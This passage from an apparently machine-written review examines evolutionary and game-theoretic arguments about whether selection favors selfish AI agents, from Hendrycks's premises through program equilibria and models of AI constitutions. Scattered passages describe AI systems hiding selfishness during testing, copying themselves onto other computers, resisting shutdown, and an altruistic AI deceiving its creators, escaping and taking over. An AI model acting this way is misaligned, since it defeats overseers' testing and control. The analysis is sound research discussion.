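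In premise 4, "selfish" describes behavior and doesn't require ill will. The lancet liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, but the fluke has no ill will toward the ant. By the same standard, Hendrycks writes, an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts as selfish those systems that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable successors, since this reduces human control.

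### Why cooperation might leave people out

Hendrycks grants that evolution has produced a great deal of cooperation. In Premise 5, he answers the hope that it will do so again by going through the mechanisms that produce cooperation one at a time.

Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer the other. An AI agent about as capable as a person might gain by trading favors with people, but a far more capable one would gain little. People cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and Hendrycks expects advanced AI agents to treat us much as we treat ravens.

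Kin selection favors helping those who carry the same inherited information. People share more of this information with cows than with any AI system, so kin selection would lead AI agents to favor each other over people. Group selection would do the same. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops, and a group of AI agents would have no reason to include people who add nothing to it.

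Hendrycks considers the objection that more intelligent agents may be more moral, and replies that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and agents that know them also act on them. An agent convinced that it should maximize total pleasure, for example, might conclude that digital minds would use the planet's energy better than humans do.

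Hendrycks is more hopeful about mechanisms that people would have to build. People could reward good behavior in training, add an artificial conscience that blocks immoral actions, and help cooperative AI agents form a coalition against selfish ones. He warns that each of these could fail, and that the coalition might turn against people.

### Breeding for docility

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Lewontin's conditions cover both dog breeding and evolution in the wild, but the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from the wild. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. When a dog attacks people, breeders often kill it or stop it from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural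 selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. When they wrote, AI systems met this test because developers decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems need not be safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AI.

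Hendrycks anticipated the objection, arguing that developers choose whatever keeps them competitive, so what looks like deliberate breeding is mostly natural selection working through them. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, under strict regulation. They concede that AI has far more uses than either technology and that its inner workings are much harder to understand, but see no reason why these differences should favor selfishness in particular.

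The comparison with airlines is reassuring about failures that customers can see and that harm them, such as plane crashes. But an AI system that only appears useful may keep its customers happy for years, and one that puts other people out of work may be exactly what its buyer wanted. Market pressure does little to prevent either, so much depends on regulators and on what testers can detect.

An agent that understands how people test it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. For example, suppose 90 percent of candidate systems are docile, 9 percent are openly selfish and 1 percent are selfish but hide it. If testers reject every openly selfish system, they remove nine-tenths of the selfish systems, and the share of hidden ones rises only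 from 1 percent to 1.1 percent (1 in 91).

The hidden systems need an advantage after release to become common. If they spread 5 percent faster than docile systems in each generation, they would make up half the population after about 92 generations. That would give developers many chances to notice them, unless generations become very short, and Hendrycks imagines several passing within minutes.

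Boudry and Friederich do accept his conclusion for AI systems that "go feral", meaning they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But one system's plan doesn't control the others, and competition still selects among companies even though they plan too.

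### If AI systems start copying themselves

In 2026, researchers disagreed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about how close such a situation might be. The dispute began with *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels on AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes between two settings. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and people lose control of it.

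Drawing on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, they conclude that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. They see steps toward such a scenario in agents that deploy themselves and software that improves its own learning rules. AI could also evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. The three therefore want AI reproduction to stay under complete and centralized human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute.

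Boudry welcomed the distinction, which resembles his own. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he wrote that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He also sent the journal a letter arguing that the paper overstated how close the danger was.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. Testers can judge a complex system only by what it does, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100,000 trials without such a failure. Over a billion uses, it would fail about 1,000 times.

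They also argue that the two scenarios overlap. A system that deceives people, whether because of evolution or training, gains leverage over them that it could use to acquire the ability to copy itself. They cite a 2025 study led by X. Pan in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 study led by A. Air in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there.

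These studies show that people can't rely on AI systems being unable to reproduce. They don't show an ecosystem, which would also need copies that vary, pass on their differences and survive long enough outside human control to compete. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying isn't yet a result of evolution, but argue that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't make the ecosystem scenario more likely.

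It is also unclear what regulators should measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeding and ecosystems will be hard to apply until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as what the model can do.

### Where the preference models bear on the argument

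The models of preference evolution assume that selection operates and that a known payoff drives it, which is much of what Hendrycks and his critics dispute. The models therefore can't test premises 1 and 2, but they are relevant to the claim that agents with fewer scruples spread faster, and to the question of who benefits when agents cooperate.

Hendrycks's point about options holds if everyone else's behavior stays the same, but in the sequential prisoner's dilemma that behavior changes. Clients will trust an AI agent with money if they can see that it is unable to cheat, but not if they can see that it is free to. The option to cheat is an advantage only if clients can't tell the two kinds of agent apart and trust both. So premise 3 depends on whether people can see an agent's constraints before they deal with it, and on whether they are free to refuse. The economists Jeffrey Ely and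 Balázs Szentes have studied selection among AI systems in a market of this general kind.

In his lecture slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) argues more broadly that a population of mostly altruistic agents would be unstable because selfish agents could immediately exploit it. This is true of unconditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, but not of the altruists in the teamwork game, who recognize a selfish newcomer and do less for it.

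Visibility can also favor harmful agents. An AI system that is hard to remove benefits in much the same way as a racketeer known to enjoy revenge, because people leave both alone to avoid trouble. A company that foresees the trouble can choose a different system, but a company that has already installed the system is more likely to keep it if it knows how hard removal would be.

The models mostly support Hendrycks on premise 5. In the teamwork game, k is the amount each partner's effort adds to the return on the other's. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.02, the stable degree of altruism falls from 1/3 to about 0.01. The game assumes two equal partners, so it is only a rough guide to dealings between people and much more capable machines. Still, it suggests that an agent gains little from visible kindness if the recipient's response hardly matters to the agent.

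If copies of one AI model deal mostly with each other, the assortment σ between them is close to 1, and selection can favor cooperation among the copies even when nobody can see their preferences. But that cooperation need not extend to people. The parochial agents that did best in Wang and Wu's model of partner choice cared about their partner only if it was of their own type.

But people can affect an AI agent's fitness without contributing to its work. Owners and breeders, for example, decide whether a breed of lapdog continues, even though the dogs do little for their owners. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they have something to offer even the most capable systems. Premise 5 therefore depends on premise 2, and becomes much stronger if people lose control of copying.

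### Behavior that spreads and the motive behind it

Hendrycks says that he is describing behavior, but he sometimes draws conclusions about motives too. In his introduction, he writes that selfish AI agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", which doesn't follow from how they behave.

The commenter EJT made this objection in March 2023 under *AI and Evolution* (2023), a forum post that summarizes Hendrycks's paper. Behavior is evolutionarily altruistic if it raises another's fitness and lowers one's own. It is functionally altruistic if the agent acts out of concern for the other's welfare. Parents who care for a child out of love are functionally altruistic, but their behavior is evolutionarily selfish because the child carries their genes. A babysitter who works only for money, and has fewer children of their own as a result, is functionally selfish but evolutionarily altruistic.

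An AI system can also be functionally altruistic and evolutionarily selfish. If people prefer to keep and copy systems that seem to care about them, real concern for people helps a system spread.

A selfish system could fake concern for people and act selfishly whenever that was safe. EJT replies that the system would first have to become patient, deceptive and aware of its situation, and people might select against selfishness before then. An unselfish system also isn't always less flexible. It can care about people without having a rule against lying, so it could also deceive when it thought the stakes were high enough.

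Hendrycks does have an argument about motives, which he calls "fitness convergence". If AI agents can rewrite their own values, some may choose to value fitness above everything else. He expects them to outcompete agents that also value beauty, pleasure or relationships, until only fitness maximizers have influence. He notes elsewhere that hoarding power can reduce fitness, for instance when an agent would spread further by giving resources to its offspring. His fitness maximizers would therefore seek to spread their own kind and want power only when it helped them do that.

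In the preference models, valuing something besides fitness can raise fitness, as it does for a rare altruist in the teamwork game. A fitness maximizer that could rewrite its values and expected others to see the change would have a reason to become such an altruist. Frank's 1987 article raised the same possibility for people who could choose their own preferences.

Even when agents can't see each other's motives, fitness convergence doesn't follow, because selection favors motives that lead to the same behavior equally. Competition can remove every agent that does less to spread than its rivals, but the remaining agents could have motives other than wanting to spread.

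### Unselfish agents that gather resources

In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2013) rejects the idea that evolution pushes the world toward ruthless competition without empathy. He argues that anyone who cares about the future has reasons to survive and to gain and protect resources, whatever they hope to achieve. He concludes that selection favors patience and that, if selection is efficient, the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care today about what happens then.

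A simple growth model illustrates the point. Suppose three agents each start with one unit of resources and can double what they have in every period by reinvesting all of it. The first wants only to grow. The second is an impatient altruist that gives away 5 percent of its resources after each doubling. The third is a patient altruist that gives nothing away until the competition is over. After 20 periods:

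| Agent | Resources left | Given away so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power-seeker | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| Impatient altruist | 375,900 | 41,766 |
| Patient altruist | 1,048,576 | 0 |

Selection works against the impatient altruist, but it doesn't favor the pure power-seeker over the patient altruist, because the two have acted identically. The patient altruist can now give away about two and a half times as much as the impatient one could give in total. EJT suggests that altruistic AI agents could follow this strategy. They would put everything into copying themselves at first, then turn to human welfare once competition eases.

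The strategy depends on competition easing at some point. If it never does, a patient altruist either keeps waiting and never does any good, or starts to give and falls behind. Even while waiting, the altruist could be at a slight disadvantage if it has to keep working out why it should gather resources for a distant purpose. Agents that simply want resources wouldn't need that reasoning, and would gradually take over. An altruist's aims might also change over many rounds of copying, since selection wouldn't correct a change that had no effect on behavior.

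Patient agents are not necessarily kind, either. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a later paper that challenges each step of Christiano's argument, replaces altruists and egoists with people who care about the long term and those who care about the short term. It notes that Christiano's first premise would be much less plausible if it were about altruists and egoists. An agent that wants to fill the distant future with copies of itself is as patient as one that wants to fill it with happy people, so selection for patience favors both.

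People may therefore be in danger from a growing AI agent whether or not it is a pure power-seeker. While the competition lasts, a patient altruist has the same reasons as a power-seeker to resist shutdown and take resources that people need. EJT describes an altruistic AI system that expects a selfish one to escape human control and seize power. To prevent this, the altruistic system might deceive its creators, escape first and take over the world itself.

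## Inspectable AI systems: markets, programs and binding constraints

A patient altruist and a power-seeker gather resources in the same way, so observers can't tell them apart by their behavior alone. People reveal little else about their motives. Even when they talk face to face about a game they are about to play, they predict each other's choices correctly only about 60 percent of the time. Because an AI system is software, its owner can show others its code, its instructions or the limits on its actions. This might give AI agents the visibility that altruists, avengers and honest partners needed in the earlier models.

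### Delegates under public contracts

People could commit themselves by hiring an agent long before they could do it with software. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study players who hire agents to play a game for them under contracts everyone can see. They show that any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the only equilibrium of the game with hired agents.

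In the earlier example of two competing firms, both owners paid their managers for sales revenue, and each firm earned 8. If the firms together produced only 5 units, each would earn 12.5, and neither could earn more without the other earning less. So the right public contracts could bring about this outcome, and customers would then pay 7 per unit instead of 4.

Visible commitments therefore help the parties that make them, but not necessarily anyone else. Hadfield and Koh (2025) likewise warn in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a company could sell competing firms AI agents that are good at keeping prices high when they meet each other. The firms would never have to discuss prices.

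A promise to cooperate if the other side cooperates can be circular, because each side may be waiting for the other. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) design simple conditional commitments that avoid this problem. In any two-player game, these commitments can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent.

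### How two programs cooperate

Software can make a conditional promise precise. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both can submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Two copies of the program cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's copy defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The players don't need to be unselfish, since even a player that wants only its own payoff has good reason to submit the program.

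Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support a wide range of outcomes in any game, not all of them fair. Suppose one program always cooperates with its intended partner, which cooperates only 40 percent of the time. The first player averages 0.4·3 = 1.2 and the second 0.4·3 + 0.6·5 = 4.2. If each program defects against any program other than the intended one, the first player can't gain by switching programs, because it would get at most 1.

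The identity test is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if two programmers write the same rule in slightly different words, their programs will defect against each other. If 60 percent of a population ran one version and 40 percent the other, the first group would average a payoff of 2.2 and the second 1.8. Selection would favor the more common version, although the two are equally cooperative.

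One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a partner that runs on a large neural network.

A program can avoid the need for proof by running its partner's program to see what it does. If two programs simply did this to each other, neither would ever finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the result. With ε at 0.1, a meeting between two such programs, A and B, might go like this:

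1. A makes a random draw, which tells it to simulate B.
2. The simulated B makes its own draw, which tells it to simulate A.
3. This second simulation of A draws the one-in-ten chance and cooperates without checking.
4. The simulated B copies that choice and cooperates, so the real A cooperates too.

The real B chooses in a similar way. Every chain of simulations ends in cooperation, and each program passes that choice back up the chain, so both always cooperate. A chain involves ten runs on average, and only about one in 200 needs more than 50. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. The program instead copies its partner's move in a simulation, which takes the place of an earlier round.

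A partner that always defects gets 5 when the program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. The newcomer that cooperates 60 percent of the time earned 3.8 from agents that value mutual cooperation at 6. But the program cooperates with it only 64 percent of the time, so the newcomer averages 2.58, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. In this prisoner's dilemma, no partner can gain by defecting occasionally as long as ε is below one-third.

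This defense works only if a program can't tell whether it is running in a simulation. An AI system that could tell might cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, much as a selfish system might behave well only during testing.

Simulation is harder with three or more players, because each program simulates at least two others, each of those simulates at least two more, and with a small ε the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs access to the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations will go. The programs can then support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

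### Reading code, prose and neural networks

These results assume that one agent can work out what another's program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Language models read each program's code and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

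Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for one another to read. Some models had instructions to deceive their opponents when this would benefit them, for instance by writing misleading code. These models tried to exploit their opponents more often than other models did, but didn't earn substantially more than those opponents.

These accuracy figures are far above what people achieve with each other, but the task is easier in one important way, because each program's code completely determines what it does. A neural network's weights also determine its behavior, but nobody can read them the way they can read a short program. An AI system could get around this by handing a decision to a short program that others can inspect. They would learn what the program does but not what the system's motives are, and they would still need some assurance that this program is the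 one that will run.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) writes each strategy as a short prose document, instead of code, that everyone can read. In every round, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or keeps them all. Glass uses a language model to determine the choice by applying that player's document to the other's. Among nine strategies, the one that scored highest shared only with strategies that would share with it. Seven of the other eight shared with it. Four shared with the strategy that always shared, and only one shared with the strategy that always kept everything.

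In the tournament's payoffs, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five. In Glass, a stated strategy also can't differ from the one followed, because the language model carries out the same document that others read. The result is therefore evidence for conditional cooperation among accurately disclosed strategies, but it doesn't test whether they would survive competition from misrepresented ones.

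Glass does address the earlier problem of unconditional cooperators drifting into a cooperative population and leaving it open to exploitation. One of its strategies prevents this by taking from anyone who shares with exploiters. Another protects unconditional cooperators by treating each player as that player would treat unconditional cooperators. The two strategies take from each other because each punishes behavior that the other requires.

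### Choosing preferences and having them selected

An owner who picks an AI agent's goals can anticipate how others will respond to them. Selection can produce a similar commitment without foresight, by copying whatever has done well. *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) shows that the two processes can still lead to different results.

In their model, two sellers offer the same product, and the price is 1 minus their total sales. If producing x units costs ½x², leaving aside fixed costs, sellers that care only about profit each sell 0.25 units and earn 0.094. If selection acts on a visible taste for sales, sellers come to value each unit sold at 0.09 beyond the profit it brings. A seller with this taste produces more, and its rival responds by producing less. When both have the taste, each sells 0.273 units and earns only 0.087.

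Suppose instead that each seller hires an agent who bears the production costs and receives a fixed rate for every unit sold. The agent's best output depends only on its own rate, so it ignores what the other agent does. A seller can use the rate to set its own agent's output, but can't make the other seller's agent produce less. Each seller therefore sets the rate that leads to an output of 0.25, the same as if nobody had hired an agent.

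The managers in the earlier delegation example did respond to each other, and the owners' choice of incentives changed the market. So designed preferences work as a commitment only if the other side's agent adjusts to them. When nobody can see sellers' tastes or agents' contracts, selection and delegation both lead to the ordinary profit-maximizing result. In the published 1999 version, Dufwenberg and Güth stress that the two approaches model different phenomena, even though both allow for commitment.

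Owners of AI agents have more freedom than owners who hire people, because they can in principle give an agent almost any goal. Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which people choose their agents' goals and the agents then bargain. They warn that this freedom could set off a race to the bottom. In the earlier game where two players name their shares of 10, an owner whose rival has a flexible agent does best with an agent that always insists on 8. If both owners choose such an agent, they both get nothing.

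Hadfield and Koh treat selection among AI preferences as a separate question. They refer readers to Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, in which the preferences that selection favors depend heavily on how visible preferences are.

AI agents currently seem far from full visibility. Hadfield and Koh note that even developers can't be sure what their systems are optimizing, and that researchers dispute whether language models have stable preferences. AI agents also lack the identity and registration systems that let people and firms look up whom they are dealing with. Without these systems, an agent might erase or falsify a bad record.

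Markets complicate selection further, because an AI agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people have bought. Some agents may work best with agents of the same type, and others may do well by exploiting a widely used rival. An agent can therefore sell well because it cooperates or because it exploits other agents, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell which.

### A market in machines that make machines

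In the models so far, agents inspected each other to decide how to behave. Buyers can also inspect AI systems to decide which ones to keep running. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) ask whether such inspection would be enough to stop the spread of machines that devote too much of their output to copying themselves.

Each firm in their model runs one machine and decides how much electricity it gets. The machine's software allocates the output. Software of type h puts the first h units into new machines with the same software and the rest into goods for people. Machines last for one round of production, so a population of machines with h = 1 exactly replaces itself.

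Suppose each machine produces 3 units of output, and people are best off when one unit is a new machine and the other 2 are consumption goods. A copying error then creates a few machines with h = 1.05, each of which makes 1.05 machines and only 1.95 units of consumption goods. Whether this type spreads depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the software, they can pay the normal price for ordinary machines and nothing for machines that overproduce copies. A firm that owned one of the faulty machines would lose money by running it, because the copies would sell for nothing, so the firm wouldn't run it and the type would die out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these can keep the efficient outcome stable. Transparency isn't enough by itself, because the faulty type would spread if buyers could read the software but still paid the same for every machine.

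**If buyers can't tell machines apart,** every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty type grows by 5 percent per generation, or about 130-fold in 100 generations. In the only stable outcome, there are so many machines, and so little electricity for each, that a machine can produce just one unit, which it uses to make its own replacement. People get nothing. No mutant can invade, because no machine has enough electricity to make more than one copy.

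In the case in between, buyers see an imperfect reading of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and small errors are more likely than large ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading is never above 1.1. Suppose also that buyers respond as harshly as possible to any higher reading, by scrapping every copy of that machine.

The table shows how fast different faulty types would grow if the likelihood of an error fell linearly from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1.

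| Copies each machine makes | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

Buyers stop the greediest type but not the other two. If a machine makes δ extra copies, its reproductive gain is proportional to δ, while the chance that buyers catch it is proportional to δ². Cutting δ to a tenth therefore cuts the gain to a tenth but the chance of detection to a hundredth. So if transparency is anything less than perfect, some deviation is small enough to spread, and Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable outcome is again the one in which machines make only machines.

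The theorem shows which outcomes can last, but little about how long the bad one takes to arrive. In this example, the fastest-growing type would need about 1,400 generations to multiply a thousandfold, or about 140,000 if readings were ten times as accurate. Better monitoring therefore greatly delays the bad outcome, but it never makes the efficient one stable.

The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare toward the edge of their range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 percent chance of catching a machine that made 1.01 copies. With the same harsh response, its type would shrink by about 4 percent per generation. So a test whose errors cut off sharply at the edge could stop small deviations that a test whose errors taper off would let through.

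Buyers in the model also treat a reading of 1.09 exactly like a reading of 1, because an ordinary machine could produce either and they don't expect faulty ones. Real buyers might become wary of a product line whose readings were consistently high. Firms in the model act only on prices, so nobody bans or recalls a design when people notice that there is less to consume.

These machines have no motives. Their software follows a fixed rule, and the harmful rule spreads even though people control the electricity and buy every machine. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can favor self-promoting systems without malice. It also shows that a domesticated population can go wrong if breeders judge each animal by an imperfect measurement and breed from all that pass.

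### A visible AI that can only cooperate

Hendrycks argued that AI agents with fewer constraints have an advantage because they have more options. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study a case in which people choose a constrained system precisely because its options are limited, but the constraint still eventually disappears.

In Ao and Wu's model, people meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each uses an AI agent to act for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI does whatever its user prefers. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators. Each person sees which AI the other has chosen, but not the other's type. In the numerical example, the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and conditional cooperators get an extra satisfaction of b = 3 from mutual cooperation, so they value it at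 6, like the agents in earlier models.

Without AI, conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate only if they expect at least half of their partners to do so. If 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1, so nobody can tell from people's behavior that any of them are conditional cooperators.

The moral AI lets conditional cooperators act on their preferences. Another conditional cooperator who sees it knows that cooperation is certain and prefers to cooperate too, while a selfish partner defects. The first person to adopt the moral AI therefore values its matches at 0.4·6 = 2.4 on average, compared with 1 from defecting. In general, adoption starts once 6x > 1, where x is the share of conditional cooperators, or x > 1/6.

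Not all conditional cooperators adopt the moral AI, because those who keep the unconstrained one can still cooperate with adopters and defend themselves against everyone else. Adoption stops at 70 percent of conditional cooperators, where both choices are equally attractive. At that point, 28 percent of the whole population uses the moral AI, and a conditional cooperator who hasn't adopted it values its matches at 0.28·6 + 0.72·1 = 2.4 on average.

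Selection, however, depends on material payoffs and ignores the extra satisfaction:

- People with the moral AI get 0.4·3 = 1.2.
- Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI get 0.28·3 + 0.72·1 = 1.56.
- Selfish people get 0.28·5 + 0.72·1 = 2.12.

Conditional cooperators average 1.31 overall. Everyone gets more than the 1 they got without AI, but selfish people gain the most, so their share of the population grows. The next table shows the decline.

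| Share of conditional cooperators | How many of them adopt the moral AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

When the share of cooperative people falls to one-sixth, nobody wants the moral AI any more, everyone defects, and selection stops. Without the moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40 percent. In this example, the moral AI makes people better off for a time but leaves fewer of them cooperative.

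In this model, only human preferences evolve. The two kinds of AI don't change or copy themselves, and the moral AI disappears because fewer and fewer people want it. So the result doesn't show that a constrained AI loses a direct contest with an unconstrained one, which is closer to what Hendrycks had in mind. The result also depends on human preferences responding to material success in these games. If preferences change over generations or through slow cultural imitation, developers may have replaced both kinds of AI many times before the effect becomes noticeable.

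### Why the unconditional constraint does badly

The moral AI cooperates even with a partner who openly keeps the option to defect. The programs that read each other don't have this weakness, nor does the cautious type that kept cooperation stable when preferences were visible.

Suppose people could instead choose an AI that cooperates with other users of the same AI and defects against everyone else. If all the conditional cooperators in the example adopted it, they would get 0.4·3 + 0.6·1 = 1.8, and selfish people with an unconstrained AI would get 1. Selfish people would then do better by adopting it too. Once everyone had it, everyone would get 3, and anyone who switched back would get 1. This AI is in effect Tennenholtz's program and works for the same reason.

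Conditional cooperators no longer decline, but they don't spread either, because selfish people behave exactly as they do. A well-designed constraint can therefore protect cooperation without giving an advantage to people, or AI systems, that care about others. It also requires more transparency. Partners must be able to recognize both the moral AI and the conditional AI, but the conditional AI must also recognize its partner's AI correctly every time it decides whether to cooperate.

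### Hidden constraints, leaky constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu also vary how visible the moral AI is. The Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" that lists its provider, version and capabilities. But the card doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do. People may also recognize an AI system by its writing style, though not reliably.

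If each person sees the other's AI with probability ρ, people in the example start adopting the moral AI when the share of conditional cooperators reaches 1/(6ρ) instead of 1/6. The moral AI is less useful when partners may not notice it, so people give it up sooner. With ρ at one-half, the decline in conditional cooperators from 40 percent stops at 33 percent instead of 17. Less visibility therefore preserves more of the cooperative preferences, but only because fewer people act on them. Ao and Wu prove this for ρ above one-third. At lower values they leave the exact outcome open, but conditional cooperators still never do better than selfish people.

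A constraint that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to defect in 10 percent of matches, and partners know this but can't see when it happens. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with it, because they need only a 50 percent chance of cooperation and it offers 90 percent. Its users can now occasionally protect themselves or exploit someone, which makes the AI slightly more attractive. They keep using it until the share of conditional cooperators falls to 15.5 percent, so selection against conditional cooperators lasts longer. This holds in the example as long as the constraint fails less than a third of the time.

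In the last extension, either person can refuse to play after seeing the other's AI, and both then receive a fixed payoff below 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it too, because otherwise nobody would play with them. Everyone gets 3, so selection no longer works against conditional cooperators.

Other equilibria still favor the selfish. Suppose refusing yields 0.5, and 10 percent of people are conditional cooperators. They all use the moral AI and deal only with one another, while selfish people use the unconstrained AI and defect against each other. The conditional cooperators get 3 in one match out of ten and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.75. Selfish people get 0.5 in one match out of ten and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.95. The cooperators avoid exploitation, but they are so few that they lose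 more by refusing everyone else than they gain from each other.

Selfish people earn at least as much as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium of this version, because they can choose the same AI, refuse the same partners, and defect whenever their AI allows it. The right to refuse partners can stop cooperative preferences from declining, but it can't make them spread.

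## Simulated populations of AI agents that inherit their principles

In Ao and Wu's model, people choose between two kinds of AI agent, and only the people evolve. In Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the AI agents evolve instead. They make nearly all economic decisions, and those that invest the most in growth become more common. Unlike in Ely and Szentes's market, people don't buy or scrap anything. They control only the principles that the first agents start with. An agent can't invest in growth what it gives to people, so Chassang asks whether any starting principles can keep the agents providing for them.

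### The farming game

Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. A round has three stages:

1. Each agent chooses a seed and harvests its crop.
2. Each barley farmer meets a random hops farmer. If both agree to trade, they can make beer. If either refuses, neither gets any.
3. Each agent divides its beer between people, who drink it, and expansion.

Some farms then close, and existing agents win new farms in proportion to the beer they invested in expansion. A new farm inherits its owner's constitution, a short list of principles in plain language. Agents can see a partner's constitution before deciding whether to trade.

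Chassang's theory treats a constitution as a set of preferences. An agent puts some weight on what people consume, and it may dislike trading with certain kinds of partner. If it cares as much about people's consumption as about its own expansion, it gives away half its beer. Agents act on these preferences, but the beer they invest determines which preferences spread, so this is a model of selection on preferences.

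Suppose a trade brings each partner one unit of beer. Altruists that trade with everyone and give away half their beer invest 0.5 units per round, while selfish agents invest 1. Selfish agents therefore win new farms at twice the altruists' rate, and altruism dies out.

### Why chains of enforcement unravel

Altruists could refuse to trade with selfish agents. If everyone did this, a rare selfish newcomer would have no beer to invest. But a newcomer that gives away half its beer and trades with anyone would do as well as the residents, because there would be hardly any selfish agents to refuse. These unconditional givers can therefore spread by random drift. Once they make up more than half of the population, a selfish agent can trade with more than half of its partners, so it invests more than 0.5, the amount everyone else invests.

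A further rule, to trade only with agents that refuse selfish partners, could exclude the careless givers. But then nobody would check whether agents followed this new rule. Chassang proves that the problem recurs however many levels of enforcement the agents add. An agent can always drop the highest level without losing any trade, so no population that relies on a finite number of levels is stable.

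A population of selfish agents is stable. A lone altruist in it invests half as much as its neighbors, and an agent that refuses selfish partners has almost nobody to trade with.

A rule resists rare newcomers when it also requires trading partners to hold the same rule. Chassang's "altruistic norm enforcers" give away half their beer and trade only with agents that do the same, enforce the same restrictions and hold this requirement themselves. Agents that drop any part of the rule are excluded, so newcomers with a population share of ε can trade only with each other. They invest at most ε on average, while the residents invest 0.5(1 − ε), so the newcomers fall behind as long as they make up less than a third of the population.

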